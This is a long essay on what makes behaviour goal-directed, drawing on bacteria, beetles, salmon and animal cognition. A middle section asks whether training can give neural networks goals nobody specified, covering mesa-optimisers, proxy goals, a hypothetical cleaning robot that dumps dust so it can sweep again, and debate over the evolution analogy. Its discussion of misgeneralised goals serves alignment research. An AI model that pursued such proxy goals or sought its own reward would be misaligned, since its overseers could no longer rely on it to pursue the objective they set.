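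Nagel found the notion of an open program obscure, and he thought that Mayr's definition misclassified clear cases. The knee-jerk reflex is as programmed as anything in the body, but it does not seem to be goal-directed. Mayr also could not exclude merely automatic processes without excluding the workings of a clock, which he wanted to count as goal-directed. Nagel's main objection was that nobody can observe the program, yet people can tell that a process is goal-directed by watching it, so they must be relying on something else. Okasha rejects this argument because it confuses what makes a process goal-directed with how people recognise that it is. That seems fair, since people may well be relying on an outward sign of a hidden cause.

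More recent biology counts more strongly against the program view. Mayr's program is supposed to start the process and guide it to its end, but genes respond to conditions as much as they control them, and whether a gene is active often depends on environmental triggers. In the bacterium, DNA specifies the receptors, enzymes and motor parts, but no gene specifies reaching food or even swimming up a gradient. That behaviour depends on how the proteins interact and on there being a gradient. Biologists can still call these genes a program for finding food, but only because they have watched bacteria find it.

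Hill and colleagues object to any definition of goal-directed behaviour that includes its explanation. Biologists discovered by investigating that song is inherited in some bird species and learned in others. They could hardly have discovered this if "goal-directed" had meant "directed by a genetic program" from the start.

### Guidance from outside

Babcock and McShea (2021), in *An externalist teleology*, think that the search for what makes behaviour goal-directed went wrong with Aristotle, who placed the source of an organism's movement inside it and the source of an artefact's form in the craftsman. On their view, guidance always comes from outside, from a larger physical structure, which they call a field, that surrounds the thing it guides. Almost anything can be a field if it is large enough to contain the guided thing. A homing torpedo dragged off course by a current can recover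 while it remains within the sound that spreads from the target ship. The torpedo's electronics are necessary, but they contain no information about where the ship is. Young sunflowers turn from east to west with the sun, but stop in a greenhouse with a fixed light. They have genes for the turning mechanism, but those genes cannot determine which way the plant turns.

Babcock and McShea treat plasticity and persistence as symptoms of goal-directedness, and fields as what makes them possible. Their best evidence comes from dung beetles, described at length in *Agency as Internal Control*. A beetle that has collected a ball of dung heads directly away from the pile, where rivals might steal it, and keeps its course over stones and through grass. It steers by polarised light from the sky. When experimenters fitted beetles with small shields that blocked their view upwards, the beetles could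 not find their way from the pile. Babcock and McShea argue that an internal system would be too fragile for the task, because if the beetle relied on a stored list of every step, a single knock could send it the wrong way permanently.

The idea partly fits the bacterium, because the cell wanders at random when the concentration is the same everywhere and needs a gradient to move in a consistent direction. But the gradient does not determine whether the cell moves up or down it. *E. coli* swims up gradients of some substances and down gradients of others, depending on how its receptors respond. If its motors reacted to CheY in the opposite way, the cell would swim down the same gradient, away from food.

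The same difficulty arises with salmon. Two fish from different rivers may meet at one spot in the ocean, in the same magnetic field, and swim off in different directions. If they navigate by the field, they presumably do this because they remember different things. That memory could also bring a fish to the right stretch of coast after its stream has dried up, although it would have no smell to follow on the last part of the journey.

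Babcock and McShea accept that one cannot predict what an animal will do from the field alone, and they also allow for fields inside an organism. In their example, a swimmer heads out from the beach to get away from noisy children. They suggest that the wish for peace and quiet is a large pattern of brain activity, and that the smaller centres controlling the muscles lie within it. This preserves the claim that something larger always guides something smaller. But it also means that the swimmer's wish helps to explain the direction of the swimming, which someone who believes in inner goals would probably accept.

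The other common complaint is that the theory implies goals are everywhere. Babcock and McShea accept that a rock falling down a well is minimally goal-directed, because gravity directs it to the bottom, and the marble would presumably count for the same reason. But they think the rock has no control over itself. García-Valdecasas (2025) argues in *Living systems are targeted* that this overlooks a difference in kind between "terminal" processes, which run down towards equilibrium as the falling rock does, and "targeted" ones, in which living things use the same tendencies to stay away from equilibrium. A bacterium that reached equilibrium would be dead.

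This distinction separates the bacterium from the marble more convincingly than any of the conditions on pendulums did, but it may not give a general account of goals. A homing torpedo does nothing to maintain itself and destroys itself if it succeeds, so it hardly seems "targeted" in this sense, yet it pursues a ship more persistently than most animals pursue anything. Self-maintenance may make an end the organism's own, but it doesn't seem necessary for pursuing an end.

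### A state that stands for the end

Okasha would keep Mayr's idea that the explanation lies inside the organism but give up the genetic program. He suggests that goal-directed processes may have in common an inner state that represents the goal and helps bring it about. For example, the system could compare this state with its present situation and act to reduce the difference. The representation need not be conscious, since cognitive scientists routinely attribute representations to parts of the brain that nobody is aware of using.

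The marble is excluded because nothing in it represents the bottom of the bowl. The salmon whose stream has dried up still counts, provided that its memory of the smell really represents the stream, because a representation can outlast the thing it represents. The suggestion also explains why deliberate human action counts as goal-directed, even though it often lacks both persistence and plasticity. People change their minds, give up, or wander off after a brief attempt, but someone who abandons an article after a bad morning was still trying to write it.

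This is harder to extend to growth and physiology. A tadpole reliably becomes a frog, but saying that its genes represent the adult frog is much more controversial than saying that an animal's brain represents its surroundings. If no such inner state is common to all the supposed cases, Okasha thinks we should conclude that they do not form a natural kind, a class that reflects a real division in nature. People might group them only because they all seem to aim at something. Psychologists have found that from an early age people tend to see purpose where there is none, and scientists may share this tendency.

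The bacterium is an awkward case here too. It has a memory and makes a comparison, but the tags on its receptors record where it has been. The level *a*₀ is a kind of standard, but it applies to the activity of the receptors, and the cell can meet it anywhere the concentration is steady. No part of the cell seems to represent food or its location. On a strict reading of Okasha's suggestion, then, a bacterium climbing a gradient has no goal, although it was one of Mayr's standard examples of something that does. A more generous reading might grant it a goal, but anyone defending that reading would have to explain why the tags represent where the cell is going as well as where it has been.

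### Which end is it?

Even when behaviour clearly tends towards something, several descriptions of its goal may fit. A swimming bacterium could be seeking the molecule that binds to its receptors, the nourishment that usually comes with that molecule, or a place where it can divide. We can't tell which by watching it swim, because the three occur together in ordinary conditions. Okasha considers this the basic problem with every attempt to define goals by behaviour alone.

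Experiments can narrow down what a bacterium's goal might be. If a chemist made a molecule that fitted its receptors but was useless as food, the bacterium should swim up a gradient of it as readily as it swims towards food. That would show what the cell responds to, but not whether the response succeeded, because it would be a success if the goal is the molecule and a mistake if the goal is food.

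Hill and colleagues argue that organisms generally respond to markers of what matters, not to the thing itself. Blood has to clot when a vessel is injured, but there is no receptor for injury. The platelets that start a clot react to a short, repeated sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that they reliably encounter when a vessel is damaged. Clots can also form when they are not needed, and may then block an artery. Hill and colleagues would call this a mistake, a description that assumes the goal is to stop bleeding and not simply to respond to collagen.

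Doctors talk this way, and it is hard to see how they could avoid it. But something has to supply the standard for what counts as a mistake. Feedback does not, because the bacterium's feedback loops work equally well when they respond to the useless molecule. Fields and genes do not supply it either, because a gradient of that molecule is also a field, and the genes specify the same receptor whichever description we use. An inner representation would supply the standard if we could tell what it represented, but that is the old problem of whether a frog's eye signals flies or small dark moving things. Hill and colleagues base the standard on what the organism needs to survive, which makes the goal depend on more than the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

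### Rats, spiders and plovers

Researchers in animal cognition have looked for ways to test for inner goals. Okasha describes two criteria that the psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed for separating goal-directed action from habit. The *goal criterion* requires an action to depend on whether the animal currently wants its outcome. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food, and an experimenter then makes it dislike that food, for instance by making it ill after a meal. If the rat presses as much as before, the pressing is a habit. If it presses less, the value of the food must have been affecting what it did. The test is most informative if the lever delivers nothing while the experimenter counts presses, because otherwise the rat could learn afresh that pressing now leads to something unpleasant.

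The *instrumental criterion* requires the action to depend on whether it causes the outcome. If the experimenter arranges for a different action to produce the food, the animal must be able to learn this. Dickinson argued that rats meet both criteria. Okasha thinks the instrumental criterion is too demanding. An animal needs that kind of learning to reason that if it did one thing it would get another, but it could act on something like a desire without being able to reason this way. He would instead accept behaviour so flexible and complex that it can't feasibly be explained without beliefs and desires, though he admits that this standard is vaguer.

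The bacterium would almost certainly fail the instrumental criterion, because its signalling pathway has no mechanism for learning that a different action now brings food. The criteria are difficult to apply to coho salmon because each fish makes the journey home once and then dies. Nobody can make its home stream unpleasant after one trip and see whether it sets out on another.

Whether behaviour meets Okasha's looser standard depends on how hard someone has looked for a simpler explanation. *Portia* spiders, for example, seem to plan their detours because their rule about horizontal lines leads them along the most direct route to the prey. The route would look the same if they had planned it. To tell whether a spider is following the rule or a plan, an experimenter has to arrange a scene in which the rule and a sensible plan would lead to different places.

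Simple rules have so far not explained the behaviour of some other animals. A piping plover will pretend to have a broken wing to lead a predator away from its young, and it adjusts the display closely to the predator's position and movement. Scrub jays delay hiding food if other birds are watching, and choose places that the others cannot see. Researchers concluded that the plover wants to draw the predator away, and that explanations of the jays' behaviour fail if they leave out beliefs and desires. They may well be right, and the resemblance between bird and human brains gives some independent support. But their argument depends on having ruled out simpler rules, and a rule that no one has tested could still explain the behaviour.

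## Can training produce goals that nobody specified?

A plover that feigns a broken wing may really be trying to lead a predator away, even though nobody planned the behaviour. Whether a neural network can likewise develop goals that nobody planned depends partly on how closely training resembles natural selection. People who disagree about what AI systems could come to want often start from different views of how close that resemblance is.

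### One equation for both

Biologists predict how selection will shift a population's traits with an equation that Russell Lande published in the 1970s:

Δz̄ = *G* ∇ln W̄.

Here z̄ is the average of each trait and Δz̄ is its change over one generation. W̄ is the population's mean fitness, and ∇ln W̄ lists how steeply its logarithm rises as each average rises. *G* is a table of how much the traits vary genetically and how far they vary together. Gradient descent changes a network's weights *w* by

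Δ*w* = −η∇*L*,

with ∇*L* again standing for the slopes of the error and η for the step size. The minus sign is there because training lowers an error, while selection tends to raise fitness. Otherwise the two equations have the same form, a slope multiplied by something that sets how far to move.

A one-trait example with made-up numbers shows how this works. Half the salmon in a population score 8 for how strongly they follow a remembered smell, half score 12, and offspring inherit their parents' scores exactly. The average is 10 and the variance is 4. The weaker followers leave 0.9 times the average number of offspring and the stronger ones 1.1 times, so relative fitness rises by 0.2 over four points, a slope of 0.05. Multiplying variance by slope gives the change in the average score, 4 × 0.05 = 0.2. Counting the fish gives the same answer, because 45 per cent of the next generation score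 8 and 55 per cent score 12, so the new average is 10.2.

Suppose a network has a single weight of 10, and its error falls by 0.05 for each unit the weight rises. With a step size of 4, the new weight is 10 − 4 × (−0.05), which is also 10.2.

The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives both rules from an older equation:

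Δz̄ = Cov(*r*, *z*) + E(*r* Δ*z*).

Here *r* is the relative fitness of each type in the population and *z* is its trait value. The first term, a covariance, is the change that comes from fitter types becoming more common. The second is the average difference between offspring and their parents, weighted by fitness. *Geometric framework for biological evolution* (2026) drops the second term by assuming that offspring resemble their parents on average, as they did in the salmon. The covariance equals the variance of the trait times the slope of the best-fit line of fitness against the trait. If the trait follows a bell curve, that slope is Lande's slope.

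Frank derives gradient descent by letting the variants draw closer together until they amount to a single point. The best-fit slope then becomes an ordinary gradient. There is no variance left to set the step size, so an engineer sets it by choosing the number η. Frank fits many other algorithms into the same scheme by adding terms for momentum and noise.

Frank himself describes the law as a way of partitioning change into parts, not as an empirical hypothesis. The Price equation holds for any change in an average, including one due to luck. In *Direct From Darwin*, the philosopher Daniel Grimmer (2026) objects that Frank's scheme classifies algorithms without showing which of them an evolving population could carry out. Grimmer starts from a population that reproduces asexually, mutates blindly, and has fitnesses that do not depend on which other types are common. He proves that a narrow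 slice of such a population moves as stochastic gradient descent does (the everyday version, which uses batches of examples), provided one adds a specific amount of noise. Adam, one of the most widely used training algorithms, fits only after he alters its momentum term. This result is more informative than a shared notation, but it does not cover salmon, because they reproduce sexually and compete with one another.

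### Is training a blind search?

The learning algorithm calculates each change to the network from the score, whereas mutations arise regardless of whether they help. This gives training a large advantage when a network has many weights. With a million weights, a small random step changes the score on average by less than a thousandth as much as an equally long step in the direction that improves the score fastest, and half of all random steps make it worse.

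Grimmer cites a 2021 result by Whitelam and colleagues, who showed that randomly mutating a network's weights, and accepting or rejecting each mutation by a rule from physics, approximates gradient descent with added noise. Directed variation therefore mainly makes training faster, and it gives the process no more foresight than selection has.

Forgetting is a good illustration. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (Erden and Faltings, 2025) points out that when engineers train a network on one task and then on another, its performance on the first drops sharply, because nothing in the second stage favours keeping the old ability. For a similar reason, eyes degenerate in species that live in dark caves. The network can learn both tasks if it is trained on them together, so the loss is not due to a lack of capacity.

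A population also differs from a single network in how it can change. Selection can move a trait only if individuals vary in it, and strong selection uses up the variation it depends on. Gradient descent needs no variants and can change any weight whose slope is not zero. But a population can spread out. Grimmer describes a maze in which fitness is the same everywhere in the corridors, zero in the walls, and higher beyond the exit. Mutation gradually spreads the population along the corridors until some individuals get out. A single network in such a corridor would have a slope of zero and, without noise, would not move.

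The most important difference for goals is that people choose a training objective, while nobody chooses what counts as fitness. Fitness also shifts as the population changes. Suppose some bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours. They spread until every plant is a tree, shaded by the others and bearing less fruit than its ancestors did. Mean fitness has fallen, even though selection favoured the fitter plant at every stage. By contrast, a series of changes that each reduce a model's error on a fixed set of examples can't leave that error higher than it began, although engineers often train a model in several stages with different objectives.

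Engineers write a goal into the learning algorithm, which is separate from the network it trains, so the network does not necessarily have that goal.

### A search inside the network

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a system's purpose, which is what it is optimised to do, from its goal, which is what it optimises for. A bottle cap has the purpose of keeping water in, but it has no goal, because its designer did the optimising. Similarly, antlers have a function but no goal. The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Calling a system an optimiser is therefore a claim about its internal structure, which behaviour alone can't establish.

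Gradient descent is an optimiser in this sense, since it searches through settings of a network's weights. Hubinger and colleagues asked whether it might find settings that make the network an optimiser too. They called such a network a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word proposed as the opposite of "meta".

They expect this mainly because search copes well with variety. A fixed set of rules is enough for noughts and crosses, but chess has too many positions for that, and the best chess programs at the time used a hand-written search procedure. A network that had to learn chess without one might have to learn to search.

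They sketch the trade-off with a formula. Measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the remaining possibilities, and let training supply *P* bits in total. The network will face *N* kinds of situation, each needing its own policy. Building an internal search worth *x* bits uses up *f*(*x*) bits of training, and the rest goes into tuning the network for the *N* situations separately. The optimisation available in each situation is then

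(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*.

Suppose *P* is 1,000 bits, and building a search that adds 10 bits in each situation uses 200 of them. With 10 kinds of situation, tuning alone provides 100 bits for each, and building the search lowers this to 90. With 100 kinds, tuning alone provides 10 bits for each, and building the search raises this to 18. The search helps more when there are many kinds of situation because the network can use all of it in each one, while training has to divide its tuning among them.

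A second reason is that a search procedure can be short. Instructions for one long maze have to list every turn, but a program that solves any maze needs only a few lines. If training favours simple solutions, it might produce the general program even though the network has been trained on only one maze.

Hubinger and colleagues call the formula a toy model and give reasons why training might not produce an internal search. Gradient descent moves by small improvements, so it can find a search procedure only if parts of one are already useful. Part of a search procedure may be no better than none, the same objection Mivart raised about 5 per cent of a wing. Searching also takes time while the network runs, so a penalty on running time would favour ready-made rules. They also admit that it is unclear whether an internal search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.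 This matters because a network could pursue an end persistently using thousands of learned rules, without ever comparing plans. Their argument makes mesa-optimisers plausible in sufficiently varied tasks, but they do not estimate how often these occur.

### What success requires

A system that compares plans has to predict roughly where each would lead. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that a sufficiently capable agent must have the knowledge needed for such predictions, whether or not anyone designed it to.

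The setting is an environment with a finite number of states, all reachable from one another. The agent can see which state it is in, and each action has a fixed probability of leading to each next state. The agent receives a goal, such as reaching A and then B, or a choice between two such sequences. Let *n* be the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and let δ be its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, the agent achieves each of these goals at least 90 per cent as often as the best possible agent would.

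The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose we want to know the probability *P* that pulling a lever opens a hatch. We give the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways: the hatch opens at most *k* times in a long series of pulls, or it opens more than *k* times. Its first action commits it to one of them. A competent agent will usually commit to the likelier, so by asking again with different values of *k* we can find where it switches, and this tells us roughly how often the hatch opens. The estimate P̂ satisfies

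|P̂ − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

If *P* is one half and δ is 0.1, goals of 101 steps determine the probability to within about 0.075, and goals of 10,001 steps to within about 0.0075. An agent that succeeds at long tasks must therefore have accurate information about its surroundings somewhere in its policy, the rule that maps situations and goals to actions. An agent that needs to achieve only the immediate result of its next action doesn't need this information, and Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about the probabilities can be recovered from its choices, even if it always chooses correctly.

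Other proofs relax the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and observe only part of their environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) derives a related result from average performance on prediction tasks, and concludes that an agent must keep a predictive internal state to do well. Richens and colleagues tested their method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

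These are substantial results about knowledge, but they don't show what goals an agent will have, because the theorem takes the goal as an input. The agent pursues whatever goal it is given, and the proof doesn't cover what it would pursue otherwise. Richens and colleagues place their theorem beside two older kinds of inference. Planning derives behaviour from a goal and a model of the world, inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from behaviour and a model, and their theorem derives the model from behaviour and the goal. Each needs two of the three to find the third, so someone who has only the behaviour can't use the theorem to discover a hidden goal.

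The theorem also doesn't show that the agent plans. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it for anything in particular. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) says that the meaning of "world model" is still ambiguous, and that even a policy for choosing actions can be seen as implicitly containing one. In Cifuentes's version, the agent makes one informed choice at the start and can then move at random, and it may achieve its goal without knowing it has done so. The theorems therefore support one part of the mesa-optimiser argument, that the agent has the knowledge a search would need, but the same knowledge would serve almost any goal.

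### Goals that fit only the training data

If a network does come to have a goal, training constrains it only through what the network does. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach the door in a series of mazes, where every door happens to be red. An agent that wants doors and one that wants red things will behave identically and get identical scores. In a maze with a blue door and some red furniture they will part. The second agent is still competent, and it makes its way efficiently to the furniture. (Researchers have since trained agents that go wrong in much this way.)

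More varied mazes would separate those two goals, but variety is not always enough. In another of their examples, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward comes when the lamp lights. Because of the delay, the data identify the light as the objective. But an agent whose goal is to press the button and an agent whose goal is to light the lamp will both press as often as they can. The learning algorithm scores only behaviour, so it cannot select one over the other.

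Hubinger and colleagues also give reasons to expect a learned goal to be a proxy, something that was correlated with the objective during training. A proxy can take less reasoning to pursue. A child who cared only about having descendants would have to work out that a stubbed toe might slightly lower its chances of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain avoids stubbing its toe without working that out. But pursuing a proxy can also defeat the objective in odd ways. A cleaning robot that learned to value sweeping dusty floors would clean well in training, but might later tip the dust back out so that it could sweep again.

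"Risks from Learned Optimization" argues that many more goals match the objective on the training data than match it everywhere, so most mesa-optimisers that do well in training will have the wrong goal. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object that the same reasoning would predict that networks almost never cope with new examples, since far more functions fit the training examples than also get new ones right. In practice, networks often generalise well because training does not pick at random among the functions that fit. Whether an agent trained to reach red doors learns to seek doors or red things depends on which the network learns more easily, and we can't determine that by counting the possibilities. The red-door example still shows that a mismatch is possible, but how common mismatches are remains an open question.

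### The human example

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also supported Hubinger and colleagues' work, argue that this has already happened once, in human evolution. Over an immense number of generations, natural selection favoured our ancestors only for how many copies of their genes they left, including copies carried by relatives. Yet humans want food, sex, company and status, and they use contraception. These desires led to descendants in the ancestral environment but now often do not. If so much selection for one thing failed to produce a mind that wants it, they argue, people should not expect training to give an AI system the goal they train it for.

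Yudkowsky adds that the gap opened long after people took up farming, when technology arrived in a burst that was very fast compared with natural selection. Someone who had watched humans for most of their history might have concluded that they were reliably pursuing reproduction. A mismatch in an AI system could similarly stay hidden until the system became much more capable.

Hubinger and colleagues had used the example more cautiously, calling it an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof. They said they did not expect it to survive close scrutiny, and it has since been scrutinized extensively.

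Some critics deny that selection favoured anything as general as fitness. If a breeder picks the palest moths each year, pale moths have the highest fitness by definition, but the breeder is selecting for paleness, and fitness only measures how strong that selection is. Natural selection likewise favoured particular traits at particular times, including the desire for sex, the desire for children and the urge to protect them. On this view humans want much the same things as ever, since people still have all of these traits and foragers had ways to limit family size long before modern contraception.

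This corrects a careless way of talking, but I doubt it helps the critics as much as they hope. They describe a process that kept whichever desires happened to lead to surviving offspring, and a creature that now pursues those desires for their own sake. That is what Hubinger and colleagues mean by a proxy. The disagreement is partly about which description of a success to treat as the target, as it was with the frog and its flies.

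### What evolution built and what people learned

Pope makes a more basic objection, that evolution and training act on different things. A genome specifies how a brain grows, how it learns and what it finds rewarding, but not the person's values, which come from a lifetime of experience. Training sets the weights of the finished network directly. Training would be more like evolution if an engineer chose a network's layout and learning rule, let the network learn on its own, and judged only the final outcome, but nobody trains AI systems in quite that way. Pope thinks training is closer to what happens in one brain during one life.

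Hubinger and colleagues had noticed part of this difference. They call DNA an "information funnel" because evolution could shape the brain only through a limited set of genes, while gradient descent adjusts every weight. They also observe that early humans could not see or hear anything that would have revealed that genes exist, so they would have had to be born with the idea in order to want copies of their genes. A language model's training data, by contrast, contain an enormous amount of writing about what people want. Evolution may therefore have failed at a much harder task than engineers face.

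I think this is the best of the replies, and it greatly reduces what the human case can tell us about how likely a mismatch is, though a mismatch remains possible. People who grow up with similar reward systems come to care about chess, saints or steam engines, none of which their genes specify. If learning within a lifetime is the better comparison, it too produces goals that nobody wrote down. Pope's supporters can answer that these goals are usually related in an understandable way to what the person found rewarding, which would be more reassuring than the story about contraception.

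Alex Turner questions an assumption that both sides sometimes make, that a system trained by reward will want reward if training succeeds. In reinforcement learning, the reward is a number that determines how much the learning algorithm strengthens whatever produced the behaviour. The network usually doesn't receive this number. An agent that gets a point at each door becomes more likely to repeat what took it to doors, but nothing in it needs to represent points.

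Turner argues that training does not automatically make a system pursue reward. People sometimes cite this as grounds for optimism, because they fear a system that seizes control of its own reward. But a system that understood its own training could still learn to predict what would score well and aim at that, and training would reinforce the habit whenever it raised the score. And even if reward shapes a system without becoming its target, the objective the engineers wrote does not determine what the system pursues. On whether training can produce goals that nobody specified, Turner is closer to Hubinger than to the critics.

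### Whether humans count as a success

Jacob Cannell accepts the comparison with evolution but draws the opposite conclusion. Humans have been extraordinarily successful at copying their genes, with a population of more than eight billion, compared with perhaps a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. Cannell regards this as an example of successful alignment, since selection favoured gene copying and the brains it produced went on to increase it.

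The obvious reply to Cannell is that he is counting results, while Soares and Yudkowsky were talking about aims. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the objective that a system's behaviour appears to serve from the one it uses to choose its actions, and the two can agree for a long time. Some readers also found Cannell's argument circular because it assumes that humans are not about to build an AI that wipes them out. If they are, they will have done very badly by evolution's measure.

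One reader asked Cannell whether it would be a success if a single superintelligent system cared about human welfare as much as a randomly chosen person cares about having as many descendants as possible. Cannell said no. His argument concerns a whole species, in which individual differences average out, and he expects power to be spread over many AI systems whose selfish aims conflict while their concern for humans adds up. He conceded that the comparison would fail if one system suddenly took over. His conclusion therefore depends on a forecast about how AI will develop, which the human population figures can't support.

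### The argument without the analogy

In 2026 critics attacked the analogy again, this time to get rid of it. They repeated Pope's point about genomes and added one about genes. People sometimes present Soares and Yudkowsky's case as though genes had the goal of making as many copies of a molecule as possible. An animal could do that easily by filling each cell with spare copies of its DNA, but animals don't. Selection favours the inheritance of traits, and most people do want there to be future people who resemble them. The critics also doubted that a stronger urge to reproduce would have produced more humans, because the time people spent on other things eventually led to industry and a population explosion. Above all, they thought that researchers could now study trained systems directly, which makes a loose comparison with another process nearly worthless as evidence.

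Defenders replied that evolution's lack of goals hardly matters, since gradient descent has none either. Some also denied that the argument had ever rested on evolution. They argued that adjusting a complicated system until it scores well doesn't reveal how it does so, and therefore doesn't reveal what it will do in unfamiliar conditions. In their view, humans are only one piece of evidence for this. The critics had already accepted a similar claim, that a process that selects by some criterion can produce something whose goals differ from that criterion. Both sides therefore agree that this is possible, but they disagree about whether the human case makes it probable. I think the critics are right that the human case adds little to the probability.

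In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2026) denies that training could give present language models goals that nobody specified. He argues that living things have values of their own because they must keep rebuilding themselves or die. Selection has given them internal signals of danger and benefit, such as the bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. In his view, a language model produces text for other people and gets its goals from their prompts. Because it has nothing to maintain, he argues, it has no drive to survive or dominate.

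Heylighen may be right that such models lack a drive of that kind. But a system can pursue an end without maintaining itself, as the homing torpedo does. His argument is more about whether a system has a stake in its goal than whether it has a goal. He also holds that language models absorb human values from their training text, and that these values help them pick out what is relevant. He defines values as systematic preferences, so by his definition a model can already acquire preferences that no engineer wrote into it.

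## How complex abilities arise from parts selected for something else

The comparison between evolution and training depends on the assumption that small steps, each kept for what it does at the time, can add up to something complicated. Fossils can rarely show each step, but experiments can, including one in which the organisms were computer programs.

### Evolving a logic function

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used short programs that copied themselves with occasional errors. Each program was a loop of instructions from a set of 26. The ancestor had 50 instructions, 15 that did the copying and 35 that did nothing. A population had room for 3,600 programs, so each new one replaced a neighbour or its own parent.

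Programs with more computing time copied themselves faster, and a program could gain time by performing logic functions. It read in strings of 32 ones and zeros and wrote out another string. If the output was the correct result of one of nine logic functions, the program's computing time rose by a fixed factor. The easiest functions doubled it, and the hardest, EQU (for "equals"), multiplied it by 32. EQU writes a 1 wherever two inputs match and a 0 wherever they differ. The only logical operation in the instruction set was NAND, which gives 0 when both inputs are 1 and otherwise gives 1. EQU needs at least five NAND operations in the right arrangement, and the shortest program for it that the researchers could write by hand had 19 instructions.

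When the researchers rewarded all nine functions, EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When they rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of 50, although these populations produced nearly twice as many different programs. They also ran ten populations under each of the 36 possible arrangements that withheld the reward for one or two of the simpler functions. EQU evolved in 124 of these 360 populations, and at least once under every arrangement. Evolving EQU therefore required some useful steps along the way, but no particular one was essential. This fits the usual answer to Mivart's question about 5 per cent of a wing, which is that the early stages did something else.

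In one population, the researchers traced every step from the ancestor to the program that was most common at the end. EQU first appeared at step 111, when a single mutation gave existing instructions a new use. The resulting program had 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 of them destroyed the ability. All but one of those 35 were already in the parent program, which could not perform EQU, and 22 of the 35 also took part in simpler functions.

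Of the 111 steps leading to EQU, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The step just before EQU destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND as a separate function and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever had this defect. But when the researchers undid the harmful mutation in the first program that could perform EQU, EQU disappeared too. Of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, five took a harmful step immediately before it, and in three of these EQU depended on that step. Selection worked against the damaged programs, whereas a designer might have accepted the loss for the sake of what came next. The lineage survived only because the next mutation came in time.

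Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to complain that they had biased the experiment by choosing a function that could grow out of simpler useful ones. They replied that evolutionary theory requires exactly this. That is fair, but the experiment therefore shows what happens when complex functions can grow this way, not how often they can in nature. The researchers also set the rewards themselves, doubling them for each extra NAND operation that a function needed, whereas no one sets the rewards in natural environments.

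### A transporter under a new switch

The biologist Richard Lenski also runs a much longer experiment with living bacteria. In 1988 his laboratory started twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single clone. Every day the researchers move a hundredth of each culture into fresh medium, where the bacteria divide six or seven times before the glucose runs out. Every 500 generations they freeze a sample, which they can later revive.

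The medium contains about twelve times as many molecules of citrate as of glucose. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) traces this to a 1950 recipe, which used citrate to make penicillin more deadly during a screening procedure. Later laboratories kept the same amount although they rarely needed it. *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present, and biologists use this failure to help identify the species. But by 31,500 generations, some bacteria in one population could do so weakly. After 33,000 generations, bacteria that did it well had taken over, and the population had grown several-fold. None of the other eleven populations had gained the ability after 65,000 generations.

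Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, found the cause by sequencing 29 clones from different times. *E. coli* already has a gene, *citT*, for a protein that brings citrate into the cell in exchange for succinate, a smaller molecule. The cell uses this protein only when there is no oxygen, because the gene's promoter, the stretch of DNA that switches it on, does not work in air. In the successful population, an accident had duplicated a stretch of 2,933 DNA letters that included *citT*. The copies lay end to end, which placed one copy of *citT* after the front end of a neighbouring gene, *rnk*. The *rnk* promoter does work in air, so it switched on that copy of *citT* too.

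To test this, Blount and colleagues inserted the *rnk* promoter in front of *citT* in a bacterium that came from the same population but could not use citrate. It gained the ability, though very weakly. More copies of the new arrangement made the ability stronger. The team also collected 13 bacteria that had descended from a citrate user but lost the ability, and all 13 had lost the extra copies. Leon and colleagues also credit a mutation that turned on a second transporter, DctA, which brings the lost succinate back into the cell.

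Blount and colleagues describe the change as an exaptation. It is a modest one, since the transporter still carries citrate into the cell, only under new conditions. But the *rnk* promoter had not evolved to control a citrate transporter, and the combination let the bacteria use a food source that had been available to their ancestors but that they had not used.

### Replaying the experiment

National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations* gives the two main explanations for why the trait took so long to evolve and did so only once. The trait might have needed one extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred in any population at any time, or it might have depended on earlier mutations that only this population had. If the first explanation were correct, bacteria from any point in the population's history should be equally likely to gain the trait.

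Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, used the frozen samples to replay the population's evolution and found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells grown from 60 clones of the first 15,000 generations. Across all 270 clones tested, the replays produced 17 new citrate-using mutants, all from clones of generation 20,000 or later, so something in the population's history had made the trait easier to evolve.

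Earlier mutations could have helped in two ways. They could have made the DNA more likely to rearrange itself, or they could have made the bacteria better able to benefit once *citT* was on. Blount and colleagues separated these by giving many copies of the new arrangement to the ancestor and to bacteria from three later lineages. The ancestor and two of the lineages grew poorly on citrate, after long delays. The third lineage, the one that had produced the citrate users, grew quickly. The mutants from the replays pointed the same way. They had switched on *citT* by several different accidents, including duplications with different boundaries, insertions of mobile DNA, an inversion and a deletion. If history had merely made one particular rearrangement more likely, the mutants should have looked more alike. (Blount and colleagues could not rule out that some mutation had also made rearrangements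 in general more common.)

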